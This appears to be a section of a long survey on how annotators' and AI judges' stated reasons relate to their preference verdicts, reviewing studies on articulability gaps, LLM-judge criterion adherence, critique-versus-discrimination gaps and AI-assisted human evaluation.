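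A stated reason can also be useful even if it didn't influence the choice. If a grader chose A because it was shorter, then noticed the ibuprofen error while looking for something to write, the critique would misrepresent the grader's motive but correctly identify the danger. Because others can check whether a fault is real, doubts about whether graders know their own motives matter less to a developer looking for faults than to one who wants to know why people like certain answers.

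### Asking for reasons before or after the choice

Giving reasons before making a choice can change the choice. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55 on average when they simply tasted the jams, but at 0.11 when they first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler argued that people concentrate on features that are easy to put into words, which may not be the features that determine how good a jam is.

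David McMackin and Paul Slovic reproduced the effect in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000), but only for a task that called for intuition. In a task that called for analysis, writing down reasons improved performance. Judging a chatbot's answer can call for both intuition and analysis. Listing reasons may help someone notice a wrong dose, but it may also make them undervalue a comforting reply to a grieving user because its tone is hard to describe.

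In Hosking and colleagues' study of chatbot ratings, the error checkers also gave each text an overall score, and these scores correlated more strongly with the marked errors than the other group's scores did. The researchers attribute this to priming, meaning that the checklist made people give the listed errors more weight. But the checkers had marked those errors themselves. Anyone who notices a mistake will both mark it and lower the score, even without priming, so some of the difference would have appeared anyway. A cleaner test would compare both groups' scores with errors marked by a third group.

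The average scores for the four models and the human-written references changed by no more than 0.13 points on the five-point scale. However, the model ranked first by people who only gave scores came second among the error checkers, behind a model with fewer marked errors of most types. The gaps between these two models were small enough to be due to chance.

Wu suggests requiring annotators to state their criteria before they choose, so that the choice depends less on how the question is presented. The jam experiment shows a risk in this advice, because people who give reasons first tend to make choices that fit whatever reasons they can list. That helps if the list covers what matters, as it might for factual questions, but it also means the choice adds less information to the reasons. A choice made first is more likely to reflect qualities that the annotator can't name, but the annotator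 may then give reasons only to defend it, as Kahneman warned.

The extra time required is a weaker argument against collecting both. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, highlighting, ticking boxes and choosing took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than choosing alone, because annotators spent most of the time reading. With short answers, the extra work would probably add a larger percentage because there is less to read. Writing five explanations per pair also takes longer than highlighting. *PRIMEAPE* annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair.

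A collector could also ask annotators for a choice, then their reasons, then a second choice while both answers are still visible, and keep all three. If the second choice predicts an independent measure of quality, such as an expert's check of the facts, better than the first does, writing down reasons has helped. If it predicts worse, the first choice probably reflected something the annotator couldn't put into words.

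## How much of people's recorded preferences can be put into words

A developer who has only people's choices can still look for the reasons behind them. A language model can read thousands of preferred and rejected texts, propose criteria that separate them, and score every text on each criterion. If a model trained directly on the texts predicts new choices better than those scores do, the criteria are missing something that helps predict people's choices.

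Spangher and colleagues made this comparison in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They collected 2.8 million texts and used records of what happened to them instead of asking people for ratings. These records include whether a conference accepted a paper, a news editor put an article on the home page or Reddit users upvoted a joke. From them they built 42 tasks, each of which involves predicting a gatekeeper's verdict, an expert's selection from a pool or community votes.

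The records contain 317 million judgments, but more than two thirds of these are likes and other reactions to news outlets' tweets. Only 16 million are individual decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest are recorded as totals. The study is therefore mostly about what groups prefer, and a story's upvotes also depend on how many people saw it.

### Measuring the gap

Three kinds of model predict the outcomes. The simplest uses only programs, such as one that checks whether a code change makes failing tests pass. The criteria model adds written criteria, such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" for a mathematical answer. An LLM judge scores each text on each criterion as 1, 0.5, 0 or not applicable, and the criteria model learns from past outcomes how to combine the scores. The full model is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the texts and, in some versions, also on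 the criterion scores.

Spangher and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen preferred text a higher score than a randomly chosen text from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. They then define two quantities:

articulability gap = AUC of full model − AUC of criteria model

articulated share = (AUC of criteria model − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

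One task is to predict which stories got many upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt. The programs reached an AUC of 0.609, the criteria model 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulability gap between the criteria model and the full model is 0.127. Measured above the chance level of 0.5, the articulated share is 0.165/0.292, or 57%, and the criteria miss the other 43% of the full model's performance.

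The share depends on the models as well as on the stories. A more accurate full model would lower it, and the full model was still improving when the researchers ran out of stories to train it on. A better LLM judge would raise the share. With an earlier set of 45 criteria, the criteria model's AUC ranged from 0.619 to 0.660 depending on which of five LLM judges did the scoring.

### Searching for criteria

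The researchers repeatedly showed language models texts that the current criteria had misjudged and asked the models for new criteria. For the stories, these included "deliberate contrasts of image and tone" and "no stumbles read aloud". Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665.

A longer search might have found more. To estimate how much more, Spangher and colleagues borrowed *capture-recapture*, a family of methods that ecologists use to estimate how many animals or species they have missed. If most of the species in today's net are familiar, few remain undiscovered. Here each distinct criterion counts as a species, and μ is the share of proposals in the last round that nobody had made before. If the search has added G to the AUC so far, and tends to find the most valuable criteria first, the undiscovered criteria should add at most:

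G × μ / (1 − μ)

For the stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the limit is 0.015 × 0.367/0.633, or about 0.009. By this estimate, the criteria model would reach only 0.674 even with an endless search, far below 0.792.

The estimated limit was too low. The researchers also ran three other published methods for discovering criteria, and adding those criteria to their own raised the AUC for stories by 0.038, to 0.703. This gain was about four times the estimated limit and raised the articulated share to 70%. Across 13 tasks, allowing for these extra criteria and for the estimated undiscovered ones cut the average unarticulated share from 38% to 21%. The full model still led by 0.01 or more on 11 of the 13 tasks.

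The limit also had mixed results when the researchers tested it by cutting off searches partway and comparing it with what each search went on to find. According to a note to the main text, the limit held at all 30 cut-off points, but according to the appendix it held at only 18. It held more often later in a search, at 13 of 16 points from the third round on.

Language models proposed these criteria. The voters and editors never stated their own, and no expert wrote a rubric for the study. The gap therefore estimates how much automatic methods failed to put into words. It may be smaller for criteria written by people, since an experienced fiction editor might name qualities that the search missed.

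### Removing misleading cues

The full model could also have an unfair advantage if it uses cues that predict the outcome but are unrelated to quality, such as formatting that shows where a text came from. The researchers looked for these cues in three ways. They scrambled the words of each text to see whether a criterion still predicted the outcome, which would mean it was picking up something like length or vocabulary. They compared texts that shared a suspected cue to see whether the criterion still helped predict the outcome. Finally, they asked a language model whether the criterion measured the quality of the work or its circumstances.

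To test this procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, then wrote two criteria that depended on the mark. The procedure detected both, including one disguised as a point about comic technique.

After identifying a misleading cue, the researchers deleted it from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its statistical effect from the model's score. For the stories, subtracting the effects of 70 cues lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria model's. But the full model kept its lead in only 3 of the 13 tasks treated this way. Spangher and colleagues consider the treatment too harsh because it also removes real quality that accompanies a cue. For example, a longer story may also be better. Their objection is fair, but it remains unclear how much of the gap in the other ten tasks reflects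 preference.

Timing is a particular problem for the stories. A story's posting time and position in the thread predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the model given the story's text. Adding them to the list of misleading cues cut the gap from 0.097 to 0.037. But among stories with similar positions in the thread, the gap shrank by only about 30%, so early posting doesn't account for most of it.

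### Differences between fields

The largest gaps were in creative writing and peer review, where the criteria missed 34% to 39% of what the full model could predict. They missed up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in coding, where developers often assume programs can check quality. The table's examples use the criteria from the researchers' own search.

| Outcome to predict | Criteria model | Full model | Articulated share |
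|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for a story | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of a paper | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Acceptance of a paper | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Selection of a paper for a spotlight or talk | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Merging of a code change | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Votes for a mathematical answer | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Upvotes for a joke | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |

Criteria such as misdirection and shareability predicted most of what the full model could for humour, which the researchers had expected to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. People might find it hard to judge how widely a joke will spread. This may be easier for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, so a criterion that works for an LLM judge might be useless on a form for human raters.

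Academic honours such as spotlights were only slightly more articulable than citations. The spotlight figure is uncertain because neither model predicted spotlights well, and the estimated value of undiscovered criteria was large enough to close the gap. The broader pattern across 28 tasks is better supported. The median gap was 0.022 for expert selections, 0.044 for gatekeepers' verdicts and 0.047 for community votes, and the gap tended to be larger when more people contributed to an outcome (a correlation of 0.46).

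Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a community and can't fully state. Another possible explanation is that curators who have to defend a choice favour qualities that are easy to state. Either explanation would fit a correlation of this size, which leaves most of the variation between tasks unexplained.

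### Missing reasons and wrong weights

Even if the list of criteria were complete, a gap could arise because the criteria model combines the scores badly, for instance by missing a veto or an interaction. A positive C in the lens model has the same ambiguity.

The researchers tested this by trying more flexible methods of combining the criterion scores, including decision trees, neural networks and a model with a term for every pair of criteria. None improved predictions for new texts. They also built a system that sorted texts into groups and fitted separate weights for each group. Sadler's account of markers who use different rules at different grade levels might suggest this approach. The system did worse than the ordinary criteria model, with an AUC on stories of 0.612 against 0.670.

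Second, they tried to reconstruct the full model's scores from the criterion scores. The reconstruction had a correlation of only 0.56 with the real scores, lower than expected if the full model were only weighting the same criteria better. The researchers then took the part of the full model's score that was unrelated to any criterion and gave it to the criteria model as an extra input. For the stories, this raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.773, closing 0.108 of the 0.127 gap, or 85%.

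Together, these tests are good evidence that the criteria model for stories was mainly missing reasons, and that better weights wouldn't have helped much. The 85% may include some misleading cues, which the full model can also pick up. It could also include detail lost when the judge rounded each criterion to three levels, but averaging eight readings of every criterion narrowed the gap for stories only from 0.121 to 0.111.

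Weights mattered much more in the tasks that involved predicting which posts Reddit moderators would remove. With a single set of weights for four communities that feature longer posts, the criteria model had an AUC of 0.606. With separate weights for each community, it reached between 0.70 and 0.84. Most of the apparent gap arose because the communities cared about different criteria. Separate weights for story genres, government agencies or academic subjects didn't help in the eight other tasks where the researchers tried them.

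### What the criteria left out

A reason can be missing from a list of criteria and still be easy to write down. In another test, a language model described each story in about 60 words without seeing the votes or the criteria. The researchers trained one model on these descriptions and another on the full stories, using all 76,867 training examples. The model trained on descriptions had an AUC of 0.771 and the one trained on full stories 0.802, compared with 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions therefore kept 77% of the full stories' advantage over the criteria.

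The descriptions reported what happened in each story, and the model learned from thousands of votes which kinds of events readers liked. The descriptions didn't depend on praising good stories, since rewriting them as plot summaries without evaluative language made almost no difference in a smaller trial (0.741 against 0.746). Like the warfarin critique, they were useful only when combined with knowledge of which details mattered.

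Two human annotators also read texts that the full model had judged correctly and the criteria model had not. They often pointed to clear writing, a twist or a new idea. Novelty is hard to judge from one text alone because it depends on what other people have written. For citations, the researchers also told the criteria model whether the most similar papers in the training data were highly cited. This closed 46% of the gap with the full model, but it did not help with jokes.

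The researchers also asked the LLM judge to predict the outcome directly, without using the criteria. For citations, this overall score had an AUC of 0.835 alone and 0.868 combined with the criteria, close to the full model's 0.884. The overall score therefore added a lot of information to the same judge's criterion scores. But the judge may have memorized which papers became famous. For stories, where it would have less to memorize, its overall score was less accurate than the criteria.

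Peer review is the only field in the study with scores from several individual raters. The average recommendation from a random half of a paper's reviewers predicted the conference's decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model using the text. But the decision-makers read those recommendations first, so much of this accuracy may reflect the reviewers' influence.

### Choosing texts by criteria alone

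Developers often use scores to pick one text from several, so Spangher and colleagues compared how often people had preferred each model's pick. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two models disagreed about which paper was more likely to be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria model. The ratio was 2.1 for paper acceptance and 1.5 for story upvotes.

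Criteria can be unsafe to use for selection even when the articulability gap is small. On a mathematics question site, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, but selecting with the criteria model did more harm for accepted answers. The harm depends on how close the best candidates are to each other, which an AUC for the whole task doesn't measure.

The researchers then had the models rank pools made up mostly of AI-written texts. On average, the full model's top-ranked text came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked text came at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For a prompt about a necromancer, the text the criteria model ranked first was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had plenty of escalation. The text the full model ranked first was a first-person account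 with no dialogue and a distinctive voice. Each model ranked the other's top text about tenth out of 22.

Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting for stated criteria loses the preferences that nobody has stated, while selecting with the full model mostly keeps the stated ones. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. The result fits their conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because no person judged the generated texts. The difference was also likely from the start, because the full model had access to the criteria's signal, while the criteria model couldn't detect the unstated qualities.

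### Extracting criteria from chatbot preferences

Other researchers use similar methods on pairwise preference labels for chatbots, mainly to find out what a dataset rewards. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of labels into written principles, then has a language model choose between answers using only those principles. If its choices match the original labels, the principles summarize those labels reasonably well. A developer can also read the principles to look for biases, such as a preference for long answers.

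Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's in my human feedback?*, use a neural network to find recurring differences between the answers in each pair and a language model to put them into words. Across seven datasets, a few of these differences accounted for most of what an ordinary preference model could predict. They also found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, sometimes in favour of toxic answers. *From Weights to Words* (2026) aims to let people edit what a preference model has inferred, as well as read it.

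Short lists did well in the larger study too. Spangher and colleagues tried a method in which one language model repeatedly revises the instructions that another follows to write a rubric. For jokes, it produced eight criteria that reached an AUC of 0.678, close to the 0.689 from a list of 74. If a few criteria capture most of what can be stated, a form for human raters doesn't need to list dozens of them.

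A criterion can predict annotators' choices without being the reason for them. If longer responses also tend to be more accurate, a search for criteria can pick out length when annotators were choosing for accuracy, and the same can happen with a reward model. If the developer added the extracted criteria to the rating form, annotators could score them directly, and the developer could then measure how much information the overall choice adds to those scores.

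## AI judges: verdicts compared with their own criteria and critiques

An LLM judge can score an answer on every criterion, write a critique of it and give an overall verdict, then repeat the process with no memory of the first attempt. Few human raters could do this, so some tests are much easier to run on AI judges than on people. Researchers have used such tests to check whether a judge's verdict follows from its own criterion scores and whether its critique supports its verdict.

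### How well criterion scores explain the verdict

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, audited four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. In a single reply, each judge compared a chatbot's answer with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Each time, the judge chose one of five labels, ranging from one answer being much better to the other being so, and the researchers converted the labels to scores from 1 to 5.

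Their measure, *schematic adherence*, is the share of the variance in a judge's overall verdicts that a regression on its own criterion scores explains. The linear version fits one weight for each criterion score f:

verdict = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + b₅f₅ + error

The polynomial version adds the square of each score and the product of each pair, for a total of 20 terms, so it can capture some interactions. Schematic adherence is the R² of whichever version fits better. The linear R² is the square of Rₛ in the lens model equation.

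| Judge | Linear R² | Polynomial R² | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87–91% |

Criterion scores explained a similar share of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and in NIH reviewers' overall scores, so GPT-4o-mini's result would be ordinary for human raters. DeepSeek's verdicts were only weakly related to the criterion scores it gave in the same reply.

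The audit didn't compare the unexplained part of the verdicts with human preferences or any other target, so it can't show whether that part adds information.

### Is the unexplained part noise?

Feuer and colleagues conclude that rankings based on such verdicts can be largely noise, but their instructions to the judges suggest another explanation. They told the judges to use only the five criteria, but also to consider, before giving a verdict, how to weight those criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that put correctness first for a physics question and style first for a poem would have been following instructions. A regression with one set of weights for all 500 questions would leave that difference unexplained.

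Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Take an extreme judge whose verdict simply copies one of the five criterion scores, a different one picked at random for each question. If the criteria vary equally and each pair correlates at ρ, the best single set of weights is a plain average, which explains a share (1 + 4ρ)/5 of the variance in the verdicts:

| Correlation between criteria | Explained | Unexplained |
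|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.93 | 94% | 6% |

Smaller changes in the weights would leave less unexplained. Under these assumptions, reweighting can't account for all of the 87–91% that was unexplained for DeepSeek without reasoning. Whether it can account for the unexplained share for the other judges depends on how closely their criterion scores correlate.

Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If individual judgments correlate that closely, changing the weights could hardly have changed the verdicts, so the reweighting explanation fails. If the figure instead describes how similarly the criteria rank whole chatbots, after averaging over hundreds of questions, the scores for a single answer could differ much more. Reweighting could then explain a large part of what is missing for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo and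 QwQ. Fitting separate weights for different kinds of question would help settle this. The paper defines a version that does so, but the adherence scores above use one set of weights for all questions.

Simple interactions are a less likely explanation, because the polynomial terms raised R² by only 0.02 to 0.04. Formatting problems may have contributed, because the researchers' program recorded a tie when it couldn't find a score in a judge's reply. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's criterion scores without reasoning, which is probably too few to explain most of the gap.

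Running the judge twice tests for noise more directly. If the parts of the verdicts that the criteria don't explain agree between runs, they aren't random, though they could still reflect bias. Other studies of repeated scoring suggest that much of what distinguishes AI judges is stable. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges twice on five benchmarks, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. The two scores were identical 64% to 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark. On five-point scales, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score both times in 87% to 94% of cases.

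In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 Brazilian school essays three times each. Differences between repeated scores made up 7.8% of the variance. Differences in the judges' general severity made up 16.7%, and their stable disagreements about particular essays made up another 14.3%. Averaging repeated scores would remove only the 7.8%, so it makes a judge more consistent but not much more accurate.

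Kim and colleagues also reversed the rating scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, then converted the scores back. On one set of summaries, GPT-4o-mini's scores matched its original ones 65% of the time, compared with 90% when the scale stayed the same, so the numbering itself was affecting the judgment. A stable verdict can also be uninformative. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that seven judges scored an average of 0.945 for keeping the same verdict when only the style of a text changed, but 0.319 for responding when the quality under evaluation changed.

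Repeated runs also need a check that each reply is new. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of the repeated judgments in one study were at first exact copies, because the service that passed requests to the models was returning stored replies. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) treats low adherence as a bias whose effects a developer should limit. Its method pulls the scores towards the middle of the scale and adds enough random noise that a bias of the measured size is unlikely to move them by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. Treating low adherence as a bias makes sense if the verdict ought to follow from the criteria by one fixed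 rule, but if the judge was adapting its weights to the question, the method obscures useful information. The experiment uses the same benchmark and four judges as the first audit, so it doesn't show whether the judges developers use in late 2026 also have low adherence.

Adding up many verdicts largely hides the mismatch. When Feuer, Tseng and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking of chatbots, the criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ranking scores. They object that the ranking conceals how uncertain the individual judgments are. But averaging should also remove noise and changes in how the judge weights the criteria from question to question. For someone who only wants to rank chatbots, the overall verdict added almost nothing to the criterion scores.

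### Criteria that rise and fall together

Correlations above 0.93 could mean that the judges can't tell the criteria apart, as Feuer and colleagues suggest. They could also arise because some answers are better or worse on nearly every criterion. The chatbots in one of their comparisons ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022 that would do badly on almost any criterion. Human ratings can be as closely correlated. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and overall helpfulness in the human labels of an NVIDIA dataset.

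Sunkavalli tried to separate the halo effect from real overlap between the criteria, first using a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, criterion difficulty and judge severity. If a judge's remaining errors on different criteria were correlated, a general impression was probably influencing all the scores. In the comparison planned in advance, the average correlation was 0.26 for the AI judges and 0.15 for trained human markers, but the humans had marked different essays on different criteria.

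When AI judges and humans scored the same two sets of American essays on the same criteria, the result reversed:

| Essays | AI judges, median | Two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question open because the estimates depend heavily on the method. The estimates for the same human markers ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model covered only humans. There is no good evidence here that AI judges have a stronger halo effect than people.

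Scoring each criterion in a separate request reduces the effect. For six inexpensive judges, this cut the median correlation between leftover errors from 0.31 to 0.16, and it helped five of the six. A judge given one criterion at a time can't copy its verdict on clarity from its verdict on accuracy, although it may still form the same general impression each time. When Feuer and colleagues also tried separate requests, the scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed much the same.

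More distinct criterion scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three AI judges from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of an answer and a criterion. The judges applied a rubric either one criterion at a time or all at once, which made little difference to how they compared with a fixed competitor. With one criterion at a time, they did significantly better than the competitor in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in 4. With the whole rubric, they did significantly better in 3 and significantly worse in 4. Separate requests cost about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once.

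Chen and colleagues point to the risk that a judge given a rubric will ignore anything the rubric doesn't list. Separate requests don't remove this risk. An overall verdict could account for what the rubric leaves out, but perhaps only if the judge gives it in a separate request too. A judge that has just written five criterion scores may let them determine its verdict, much as an interviewer might mentally average six ratings.

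### Detecting a flaw and pointing it out

A verdict can also contain information that the judge's written critique leaves out. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by comparing the same model's abilities in generation, discrimination and critique.

Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, the question asks about the setting of a story, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom without mentioning that it is in the video game Minecraft. The researchers trained each model on all the tasks together, so that anything it had learned for one task would be available for the others. They measured the three abilities as follows:

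- Generation is the quality of the answers the model writes.
- Discrimination is how well the model can say whether an answer has a flaw. The researchers read this from the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no", which yields a score between 0 and 1.
- Critique is how well the model can state a specific flaw, such as the missing video game. Human labelers judged whether the critique was valid and helpful.

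They also used artificial tasks in which a program could check everything. In one, the model added two six-digit numbers. A valid critique had to name a wrong digit and give the right one, whereas discrimination only required saying that the sum was wrong.

Saunders and colleagues compared models' discrimination and critique abilities by the quality of the answers each could help select, for instance by picking the better of two. Discrimination did better than critique, and the gap showed no clear sign of closing as models got larger. The researchers inferred that the models had relevant knowledge that didn't appear in their critiques. If so, a model's yes/no score would have added information for someone who had only its critique.

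However, a model can detect that an answer is flawed without identifying a specific flaw. For example, if summaries of long passages usually leave something out, a model that has learned this can assign such a summary a high probability of being flawed without finding what is missing. Stating a valid flaw is also a harder task. The gap therefore doesn't show that the models failed to report flaws they could have described.

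These models date from 2022. The closest recent measurement is in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They took correct answers to questions in fields such as medicine, law and mathematics, and had GPT-4o write a second version of each with one planted error. Seven judges then chose the better answer in each pair and explained why. When judges chose correctly on the harder pairs, their explanations identified the error between 44% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92% of the time (Claude Haiku 4.5). The samples were small, and the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%.

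A judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, so a right choice with a wrong explanation doesn't necessarily show unstated knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 89.7% of the harder pairs, and Li and colleagues estimate that it both chose correctly and identified the error in 76.9%. If it had guessed in all the other pairs, it would have been right about 88% of the time overall. Its choices therefore provide almost no evidence of knowledge missing from its explanations. Li and colleagues used another AI model to check the explanations. In a sample that a person reviewed, that model rejected some good explanations but accepted no bad ones, so the true gap between correct choices and correct choices with the error identified may be smaller.

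An AI judge's critique is sometimes more accurate than its score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares the marks that AI judges and experts gave to students' mathematical work. In two of its examples, the judge named the student's main error but still gave too many marks, so a reader of the critique could have corrected the score. The experts required certain steps, while the judge gave generous credit for work that seemed to be heading in the right direction.

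### Checking whether a critique supports the verdict

Some audits check only whether a judge's verdict contradicts its explanation. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o reads a judge's verdict on a piece of code along with the explanation, and labels the pair as consistent, contradictory or unclear without assessing the code itself. For example, a "no" followed by an argument that the code does what it should would be contradictory.

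*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sets out different rules for such an audit depending on the type of verdict. If the judge says an answer meets a rubric item, the explanation has to support every part of that item. If the judge says it doesn't, the explanation only has to identify one missing part. For scores from 0 to 10, the auditor only checks whether the number reasonably summarizes the explanation, and allows small differences. Allowing them is sensible because an explanation that describes an answer as mostly complete doesn't determine whether the answer deserves a 6 or a 7.

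An AI judge's verdict and critique can agree and both be wrong, and a correct verdict can come with a useless critique. *RealCritic* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark that counted a critique as good whenever its verdict on a solution was right. It proposes judging critiques by their effect, such as whether they lead to a correct solution. This works well in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, but is harder to apply to essays.

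### Scores without any critique

Some newer judges, which Rao and Callison-Burch call *decision models*, write no reasons. They read an answer and a rubric and return a probability for each permitted verdict. The study tested two of them, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, against the three AI judges that reason and write explanations.

| | Significantly better than the explaining judges | Significantly worse | No clear difference |
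|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4 of 27 comparisons | 4 | 19 |
| Decider | 8 | 5 | 14 |

The judges that explain their verdicts cost 16 to 357 times as much. Evidently a judge can reach verdicts of this quality without writing reasons, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing them.

The probabilities contain information that the verdict alone does not. On six of the seven sets of answers rated on ordered levels, Jev tended to be more confident when it was right. The chance that a correct verdict had higher confidence than an incorrect one was between 0.57 and 0.70, where 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help tell them apart. A developer could therefore send the uncertain cases to a person.

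The developer can also average the levels, weighted by their probabilities, and round the result instead of taking the most likely level. For Jev, this was significantly more accurate on four of the seven sets and never significantly less accurate. For Decider, it was better on two and worse on two.

A second AI judge catches far fewer of another's confident errors than one might expect. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 wrong verdicts on ordered levels in which Jev was most confident. The explaining judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Shared bias is therefore a particular worry when the two-rater test described for exam marking uses two AI judges.

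### Writing the critique first

A language model writes its reply in order, and each part depends on what came before, so a critique can affect the verdict only if the model writes it first. The order matters less for models that reason privately before replying, since they may have settled on a verdict before writing the visible critique.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were less consistent when they had to give a verdict immediately than when they explained themselves first, on both easy and hard questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that detailed descriptions of the criteria made scores more consistent, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved consistency further. These results don't show whether the judgments also became more accurate.

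Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models decide whether 600 answers to very hard questions were correct, using low or medium reasoning effort. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the level of effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency. But the judges could see the correct answers, so there was little to reason about. The researchers also treated the judges' own majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed, which makes the judges look more accurate.

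The wording of the instructions had a larger effect. With detailed instructions, the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a judge mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones.

None of these experiments changed only whether the critique came before or after the verdict. Their results suggest that writing reasons first can make a judge's verdicts more consistent, at least when the judge would otherwise answer immediately. As with human raters, writing reasons first should also reduce the information that the verdict adds to the critique. A developer who wants the verdict as separate evidence could ask for it in another request, without showing the judge its own critique.

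Some reward models and other AI critics now write a critique before they judge. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes how to train such a critic for mathematics. A large model critiques each step in a solution, criticises its own critique, and merges the two into a longer one. The researchers then train a second model to imitate the merged critiques, each of which ends with a verdict on the step. They designed this process because existing critics tended to repeat the solution's reasoning without examining it.

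Writing the critique before the verdict doesn't guarantee that the critique helps. In the NVIDIA experiment on preference labels, a model trained to write a justification before choosing did worse than a similar model trained only to choose. If a developer rewards a critic only for reaching the right verdict, a poor critique that happens to reach it gets the same reward as a good one. *RealCritic* found the same mistake in the earlier benchmark.

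### A choice or a score

Developers also have to decide whether an AI judge should rate each answer or choose between two. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that judges often gave one answer the higher average rating but preferred the other in a direct comparison.

Anand's study, based on 350,000 judgments, suggests that choices are better for ranking AI systems. Some judges consistently rate a particular system higher than other judges do, and adding questions doesn't average this out. With a single judge, the reliability of ratings therefore approaches a ceiling:

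ceiling = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges favouring different systems)

On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, the ceiling was 0.80 for a panel of six current judges and 0.60 when the panel also included three others, one of them deliberately weak. When judges chose between pairs of answers instead, they disagreed much less about which systems were good, and the ceiling rose to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. A developer can cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

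The wording of a rating form can matter as much as the number of judges. Replacing a general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3.

### Showing AI critiques to human evaluators

AI critiques can also help people reach their own verdicts. Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary and rate it from 1 to 7. Some labelers also saw eight AI critiques, minus any duplicates, each with a model-generated score estimating how helpful it was. They could adopt a critique with one click and edit it.

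Assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws. To check that these were real, the researchers had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw:

| For the deliberately misleading summaries | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
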